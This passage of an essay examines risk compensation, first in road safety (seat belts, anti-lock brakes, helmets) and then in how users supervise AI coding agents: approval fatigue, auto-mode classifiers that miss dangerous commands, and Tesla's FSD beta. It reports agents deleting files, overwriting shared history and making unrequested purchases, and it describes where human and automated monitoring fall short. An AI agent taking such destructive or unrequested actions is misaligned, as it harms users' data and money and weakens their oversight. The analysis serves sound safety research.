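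Taking more risks when protected can be reasonable. A driver who arrives sooner at no greater risk than before is better off, and so is a programmer who keeps good backups and therefore lets an agent work through the night. But the protection then prevents less harm than its designers expected.

The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that people lose by changing their behavior. If $B$ is the amount of harm before the protection, $E$ is the amount to expect afterwards if nobody behaves differently, and $A$ is the actual amount afterwards, then

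$$\text{offset} = \frac{A-E}{B-E}.$$

Suppose agents wrongly delete 100 customers' files each month, and a new automatic check would prevent 40 of those deletions if people used their agents as before. If deletions fall only to 70, changes in how people use their agents have cancelled 10 of the expected 40 prevented deletions, an offset of 25%. The offset is 100% if deletions stay at 100, and 125% if they rise to 110, which leaves files less safe than they were without the check. In the earlier example of a safer agent whose users stopped checking, incidents should have halved but rose by half instead, an offset of 200%.

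Extra risk-taking is less likely to cancel out strong protection than weak protection. If a check stops half the harm from each risky task, people would have to do twice as many risky tasks to bring the harm back to its old level. If it stops 90%, they would have to do ten times as many. This assumes the check works equally well on the new tasks, which it may not. Someone who trusts a check that is good at spotting deletions might connect the agent to a bank account, where the check is less useful.

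Risk compensation is worse for people whom a safety device does not protect. If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, and the driver then has 20% more crashes, the driver's risk of dying still falls by 40%, but the risk to pedestrians rises by 20%. Similarly, a feature that restores deleted files does not protect a stranger who receives an agent's messages.

### Peltzman's claim and Wilde's stronger one

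In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety features in cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman used accident data from before the rules to project how many deaths to expect without them, then compared the projection with actual deaths. He concluded in 1975 that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing only property damage had increased, which he took as evidence that drivers were taking more risks (*Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman, 1975).

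Peltzman's finding of a full offset across the country depends on his projection of deaths without the rules. If deaths would have risen faster than he assumed, the rules saved lives that his method could not count. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that other researchers had found that belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis in 1984 with nine more years of data and more variables, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some added deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

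The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. In his theory, people have a target level of risk, and drivers speed up or slow down until the danger they perceive matches it. A safety device would then have almost no lasting effect on accidents, because drivers would offset nearly all of the added safety by driving less carefully. Only measures that lower the target, such as rewards for driving without a crash, would reduce accidents in the long run.

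Wilde's best-known evidence comes from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Sweden did so in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, but accident rates returned to their previous levels within about a year. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), Wilde argues that drivers were more cautious until they realized the danger was smaller than they had thought.

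This shows that people adjust their caution to the danger they perceive, but Peltzman's model predicts the same thing. Driving on the right is no safer than driving on the left, so under either theory accidents should return to normal once the novelty wears off. To tell the theories apart, researchers need a lasting improvement in protection. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, created one in a driving simulation, and participants overcompensated for it in some of their driving behavior. But nobody can die in a simulation, so people may take risks there that they would avoid on a road. Wilde's theory is also hard to disprove because he never explained how to measure a person's target level of risk.

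### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl used them to test Wilde's theory in Munich. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose one kind of car (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*). They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

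The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. When Aschenbrenner and Biehl examined another year of the company's accidents, they again found no overall difference, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have been most useful.

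This is probably the best evidence that people can cancel a safety device's entire benefit by taking more risks, because the researchers assigned the cars at random and measured both driving and accidents. But the study covered only professional drivers at one company, and the device could have had a small benefit even though the difference in accidents was not statistically significant.

Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers questionnaires when they arrived. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. Vrolix gives the average gaps as 2.2 seconds with anti-lock brakes and 2.8 seconds without them. At 80 kilometers per hour, that difference is about 13 meters.

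Sagberg and colleagues found no difference in speed, possibly because heavy traffic kept everyone from driving as fast as they wanted. They did not assign the cars at random, so drivers who like to follow closely might have been more likely to have newer cars with better brakes. They recorded closer following but not accidents, so their result supports the idea that drivers compensate somewhat for better brakes, but it doesn't show how much of the safety benefit this cancels.

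Ordinary American drivers seem to have reacted less. In US crash records, anti-lock brakes had reduced fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road had risen by 28%. One suspected cause was that people drove faster with the new brakes. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) measured cars' speeds from overpasses at four highway sites in Ohio and used license plates to identify which cars had the brakes. Those cars were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant.

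Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting to anti-lock brakes in everyday driving. Their data do not fully support this, because they did not measure following distance, which is how the Norwegian taxis differed. But a telephone survey from the same research program gives good reason to expect less compensation in Ohio than in Munich. Many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them.

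Experience with the brakes also seems to matter. In a test-track experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 40 people drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits. The 20 who had also practiced emergency stops drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, but the 20 who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster.

### Seat belts

Seat belts allow a neater test because they protect people inside a car but not pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, since a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot rule out other changes at the same time.

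Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, largely solved this problem with data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed their laws in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of belts from nationwide trends. People are also more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this bias, the researchers used only the changes in belt use caused by the laws.

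They found that seat belts significantly reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They could reproduce some of the earlier findings of risk compensation only when they ignored people's tendency to buckle up in dangerous conditions.

The laws still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official estimate of 5,536. This gap implies an offset of 46% to 73% only if the official estimate was accurate, and it may have been too high. Deaths outside cars did not clearly increase, which is a reason to doubt that careless driving explains most of the gap.

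*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main result and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most calculations showed no effect on people outside cars. However, three of the four calculations that gave more weight to states with larger populations linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars. Riskier driving could therefore offset a small part of the laws' benefit, but it is very unlikely to offset all of it.

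Some drivers do seem to compensate for belts. Vrolix describes a Dutch experiment on a 105-kilometer freeway route in which people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear them. In another experiment, people who drove go-karts without a belt and then put one on also sped up. Both results are compatible with the state data, since a modest increase in speed among new belt wearers may cause too few extra deaths to detect.

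### Bicycle helmets

Most studies have not supported the claim, often made by opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets, that helmets make cyclists reckless. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies, of which eighteen did not support the claim, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

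Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and neither measured riskier cycling. In one, Ian Walker rode a bicycle and measured how closely cars passed him, which tests drivers' behavior. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* reanalyzed his data and found no link between his wearing a helmet and cars passing within a meter. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a computer task about inflating a balloon, where a helmet could not protect them from anything.

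The eighteen-to-two split makes the evidence look more decisive than it is. Careful people may be more likely to choose to wear a helmet. A very careful cyclist who takes slightly more risks with a helmet on can still be more careful than the average cyclist. To detect compensation, researchers need to watch the same people with and without helmets, and only three of the 23 studies did so.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three as unsupportive, but one can be read differently. In that one, cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while other cyclists rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers argue that slowing down without a helmet does not prove that people speed up when they put one on. That is true, but Peltzman's model predicts both effects, and the result suggests that regular wearers take their protection into account.

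Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reports that adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changes estimates of how well helmets protect people, but that it is unclear whether the changes in behavior help or harm. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites a more recent study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they did not. Any extra risk-taking probably offsets only a small part of the protection helmets give.

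### When people compensate

In a lecture in 2000, Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, reviewed the evidence on whether people "use up" the safety that others give them. He proposed four conditions for such risk compensation: people have to notice the protection, be affected by it, have a reason to change their behavior, and be free to change it.

These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Taxi drivers who spend all day in a car can feel how it brakes, and they presumably earn more if they finish trips sooner. Many ordinary drivers did not know they had anti-lock brakes. Drivers cannot feel an airbag until they crash, and Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that only reduce injuries. Not all the evidence on airbags supports this conclusion. Vrolix cites a study in which injury claims rose for 16 of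 21 car models after airbags became standard, though later work on more models found the effect in only some years.

Hedlund's conditions are also loose enough to explain almost any result after the fact. Cyclists surely notice their helmets and are free to ride faster, yet most don't seem to. We can say they lack a reason to ride faster, but only because we already know the result. The conditions are more useful for ruling out large effects than for predicting their size.

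None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying the conditions to agents is an inference. Users would certainly notice some safeguards. A programmer who switches Claude Code from Manual mode to auto mode sees most of the permission prompts disappear, and one who sets up a virtual machine for an agent knows why. Users are less likely to notice that the company has trained the model to be more careful, or that the agent takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. A newcomer who starts in auto mode may not notice the classifier either, having never used the agent without it. The drivers in the Dutch belt experiment and the go-kart drivers had all experienced a change in protection, so longtime users may compensate more than new ones.

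Whether a safeguard affects people depends on how often they encounter it. Auto mode changes every session, because users no longer have to stop and answer prompts. Being able to undo edits also makes users less worried about letting the agent try something, and they quickly find out that undoing works. Railway's delay matters only when somebody deletes a volume, so most customers will rarely think about it, and few are likely to plan their work around it.

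Users have a strong reason to change their behavior, probably stronger than a cyclist's. Someone who stops watching an agent can do other work or run a second agent, and an employer may expect the extra output. Users are also free to give the agent longer tasks, more accounts and broader credentials, often in a few seconds. Employers can restrict some of this, but usually nobody restricts a hobbyist.

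An agent with safeguards that its user can see is therefore more like a Munich taxi than a bicycle helmet. Its users seem likely to take some extra risks, though not necessarily enough to cancel the safeguards' benefit. Claude Code's users were already approving nearly every prompt, so moving to auto mode may not make them much less careful about approvals. They are more likely to take extra risks by giving the agent more access or harder tasks.

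The greatest danger comes when people believe they have protection that they lack. The psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix describes, distinguished between how safe people are and how safe they feel, and argued that safety falls when people's sense of safety grows faster than their actual safety. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes and the rules in PocketOS's project looked like safeguards, but neither could stop a command. A user who relaxes because of such a rule takes on all of the added risk with no gain in safety to offset it. The best remedy is to warn people about a safeguard's limits when they are likely to rely on it, for example by telling a user who is about to approve a shell command that rewinding will not restore the files it deletes.

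## Whether agent users grow less careful with experience

Studies of taxi drivers and cyclists are only indirect evidence of how people treat an agent they have used for months. Usage logs, surveys and a few experiments now cover agents directly, and most show that people approve more and check less as they gain experience. The reason is less clear. People may have calibrated trust, relaxing only as far as the agent's reliability justifies. Or they may be habituated, paying less attention to a signal because it keeps repeating. A habituated user eventually approves prompts without reading them, even if the agent is no more reliable than it was at the start.

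### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for experienced users.

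Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. A newcomer approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, interruptions are a sign of active monitoring. Some of Anthropic's internal data also fits the idea that users trust the agent more as it becomes more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, and staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If so, staff stepped in less as they came to trust the agent, while customers interrupted more, so the number of interruptions can't be a simple measure of care.

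The reasons people interrupt support a less comforting reading. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to interrupt mainly to keep the work on course. Someone who does that well can still miss a deletion, especially one as fast as PocketOS's, which took nine seconds.

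The switch to auto-approve could also raise interruptions without anyone becoming more alert, because a user whom the agent never asks can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose that users interrupt a share $a$ of turns in auto-approve and a share $m$ otherwise, and that these shares never change with experience. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns, the figures for new and experienced users give

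$$0.2a + 0.8m = 5\%, \qquad 0.4a + 0.6m = 9\%,$$

so $a$ would have to be 21% and $m$ only 1%. An interruption rate of 21% seems too high, so the switch probably explains only part of the rise. The rest could be alertness or, as Anthropic concedes in a footnote, harder tasks that need more human input.

The rise in auto-approval also has explanations other than growing carelessness. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some of the increase is people finding the setting they wanted. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months of data averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

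The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* made less of the same figures, stating in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work with agents publicly. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over the months of the study. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, which compared users by experience rather than by month, but it gives no sign that users as a whole are becoming more vigilant.

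These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did so once the agent had finished its turn, when they could still fix bad code but could no longer stop a deletion.

The share of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. The higher rate could mean that the agent wrote better code or that users checked it less carefully. An automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the agent-written commits as in the jointly written ones, which suggests that users were less careful, though the projects may also have differed.

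### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything. The comparison with commands is a bit unfair to users, because they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they seldom have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. A better measure would be how often users reject commands that they would regret approving.

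Users' settings are more revealing than reflexive clicks on single prompts, because one setting can approve many future commands that the user hasn't seen. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed nearly anything. A rule that approves every Python command, for example, lets the agent run any program it writes in Python. About 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

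For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it.

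Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure rather than preference. Some tools offer to remember an approval, and researchers have built systems that predict a user's future choices from past ones. Such a system could treat an approval given out of fatigue as a standing permission.

The same survey offers some support for calibrated trust. Of the respondents, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents worked. If people really save their attention for the dangerous requests, skimming the rest is sensible.

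Users can only be careful if they recognize a dangerous request, and the approval prompt may not help them do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Users who learn that such prompts reveal nothing may stop reading them, with fairly good reason. The solution in that case is a better prompt, because more effort from the user would not help.

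### One dangerous command among many routine ones

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

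| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The bottom row of the table shows that testers stopped six of the 116 commands auto mode let through. If their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they should have stopped about 16, so people apparently tend to miss the same commands that auto mode misses. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

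Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain this drop better than calibrated trust. By the rule of three, fifty harmless prompts rule out only danger rates above about 6%, and a rate near 6% is much too high to justify not reading the prompts. Careless testers may also have made up more of the late group, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

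These results probably overstate how careless people are, and I would expect real users to miss fewer than 86% of dangerous commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone whose customer records were at stake would surely check more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the agent, benefits when customers let it run longer, and published the experiment to explain a decision it had already made.

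The 89% figure may overstate how safe auto mode is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Claude attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

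People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to allow each action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

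Participants in Yan's study had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so suspicion soon proved useful. The oversteps in Yan's study were also mild, and a participant might reasonably have wanted $12 of travel insurance. The two percentages therefore don't measure the same skill. Still, the gap suggests that people's vigilance depends a lot on how prompts are worded and how often something is wrong.

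Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts may not solve the problem. Participants who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the oversteps that reached them, compared with 40.3% among people who saw every prompt. Fewer prompts should have meant less fatigue and a lower approval rate. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel protected, a small case of risk compensation, but Yan did not test that explanation and recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

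Experience with agents doesn't seem to make people better at catching the agents' mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Better Python programmers found more faults, but people who used agents more did no better than others.

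### Reviewers who approve more agent code

Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command, and it leaves a public record. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used that record to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last, while inline comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

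Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a smaller and less uniform change than the comparison of extremes suggests. About half the reviewers began approving more often, 28% less often, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller, so by that measure reviewers were not facing easier ones. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, because the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The approval rate also followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which counts against the idea that agents improved for everyone at once. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, which weakens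 this last check.

The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, reasoning that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before, and so would keep commenting. But comments usually point out problems, so reviewers would also comment less on better code, even if they read every line.

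Workload is a third possible explanation. The median wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so reviewers may have had more pull requests to review and less time for each. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting the bugs that later turned up in approved changes. If bugs per approved change held steady while approvals rose, the reviewers' trust was probably justified.

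Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always take the same care when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether knowing about failures makes people careful

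Early adopters can learn from one another's accidents only if hearing about an accident changes what they do. Wu and colleagues found that respondents who knew of problems with agents tended to be less careful. Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice such as an agent writing secret keys into its code. Of these, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The odds were still 2.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for where they had recruited them.

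Knowing about incidents may itself make people careless. Someone who reads about disasters every week while their own agent behaves well might decide that such things only happen to other people. Or careless approval could lead to incidents, which the developer then knows about first-hand. Both could also result from something else, such as a job that involves handing a lot of work to agents. Adjusting for frequency of use does not rule out this last explanation, because two people who use an agent daily may give it very different amounts of work.

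A common cause of this kind seems the most likely explanation. If so, the survey is little evidence of how news of an incident affects a given person, who might have been even less careful without it. But it does show that awareness doesn't guarantee care. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved actions without close review more often than other respondents, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

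A failure in one's own work may have a stronger effect, though perhaps a short one. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When the next task contained a hidden fault, programmers found it 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they found it once in 11. The second group contained only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. Across all tasks, programmers were no better at finding hidden faults after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). If the result holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful on the next task, but one success is enough to undo the effect.

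One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees reported a lasting change, saying that reading horror stories about agents had made them more cautious. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the line-by-line record of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. That could be because careful people both inspect changes and refuse risky requests, or because looking at a concrete list of changes is easier than imagining what a command will do.

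### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. In late October it began doing the same in most of its Claude apps. If users mostly approve by reflex, manual prompts made them feel protected but rarely protected them, and the change replaces those prompts with a classifier that usually works. Auto mode also suspends a user's broadest permission rules while it is on, so a rule that approves all Python commands no longer lets those commands skip the classifier.

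However, the people with the riskiest habits are not necessarily the ones Anthropic moves to the new default. Users who had already chosen a different default may get a single prompt asking whether to switch, and pinned settings don't change, so someone who deliberately chose bypass mode can keep using it. The newcomers Anthropic does move include some who would have read their permission prompts, at least for the first few weeks.

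Anthropic also supports the change with data from real use. In May and June 2026 it looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users need to know the rate among all sessions, not just flagged ones. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, making the rate higher in auto mode. People who chose auto mode before it was the default may also have differed from those who did not.

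The best argument that the change confirms a bad habit is that long use of automated systems wears away the skills people need to supervise them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practiced its operator is when it needs help. Auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, so the user's first decision of the day may be about a command that the classifier has just blocked three times.

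This objection would be stronger if manual prompts gave people useful practice, but Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition, and the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied gained nothing measurable from using agents often. So auto mode probably makes the habit of approving commands unread matter less. It does nothing about the wider habit of not watching what agents do, and may well encourage it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments and that employers rotate the people who supervise agents.

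Developers can also reduce approval prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where commands can run without approval, reduces prompts by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, but its protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention or a classifier's judgment.

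Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This could reflect risk compensation, but users who no longer stop to answer prompts can finish more work without being any less careful, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with.

Even if the 25% increase in work is entirely risk compensation, it would cancel little of auto mode's benefit. In the experiment, auto mode reduced the dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116. If 25% more work brought 25% more dangerous commands, 145 would get through, cancelling less than 4% of the reduction. Assumptions less favorable to auto mode give a larger offset but the same conclusion. If users would have caught 60% of dangerous commands, as Yan's participants did with oversteps, and auto mode catches 83%, the number getting through falls from 40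 in every 100 to 17. The extra work raises it to about 21, cancelling 18% of the reduction.

Those calculations assume that users don't also give the agent riskier access. Pull request counts can't show whether they do. Researchers could find out by recording which credentials and live systems people let their agents use before and after the switch.

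## What driver-assistance beta programs taught and cost

People have not used AI agents long enough for anyone to know how years of supervising them affect attention, but partly automated cars have a longer record. Since 2020, Tesla has let customers test software that drives on public streets while they watch it, and regulators, courts and psychologists have examined the results. The program shows how much a company can learn from early users and what can happen when those users look away from the road.

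### Watching a car drive

In a partly automated car, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over the moment something goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Tesla has two such systems. Autopilot, the older one, is meant for highways and keeps the car in its lane and a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets, including turns, traffic lights and stop signs. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the driver "must constantly supervise the feature and intervene", even though the name FSD suggests that the driver can relax.

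Driving with either system is like running an agent in auto-approve mode. The car changes lanes without the driver's approval, so the driver can prevent a mistake only by noticing it and interrupting.

Tesla released FSD Beta in October 2020 to a small group of owners it had chosen. A year later it let others apply. Applicants agreed to let Tesla monitor their driving, and the company gave them a safety score based on events such as hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely. Tesla first admitted applicants with perfect scores, then lowered the required score in steps. In November 2022 it opened the beta to anyone in North America who had paid for the feature, whatever their score. By February 2023, 362,758 cars had the software or were about to get it.

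This was a more gradual start than most agents get. But the score measured how smoothly people drove, and a smooth driver may still be bad at a tester's job, which is to watch a machine drive and catch its mistakes. Selecting careful drivers also meant that Tesla learned little in the first two years about how careless ones would use the software.

In 2024 Tesla dropped "Beta" from the product's name and called it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Drivers still had to supervise the car, though Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has often suggested that this duty would soon end. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would let people text while using FSD, probably within a month or two. Six months later Tesla had not done so, and its website still warned that the feature required active supervision. About 3.2 million Teslas now have FSD, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe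 into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

In September 2026, Tesla also started a commercial driverless service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the cars (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

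### How a takeover could become a software fix

Tesla gets far more from its testers than a typical bug report contains. Each car has eight outside cameras, and the company collects video of crashes and of moments when the driver took back control. Hundreds of data labelers in a Utah office watch these clips, mark good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. The engineers use the labeled clips to train the software and send the new version to customers' cars over the internet. Staff can judge whether it is better by checking how many miles cars travel between takeovers. Reuters (2026) learned how this works from nine former labelers and a former engineer.

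The process does not rely on the assumption that users will report what they find, which is one of the weakest in the case for early release. A driver flags a failure just by grabbing the wheel, and the video shows the setting, which a written complaint might leave out. The video also captures near misses, and one team in California, known informally as the "trauma team", focused on cars that had nearly hit pedestrians.

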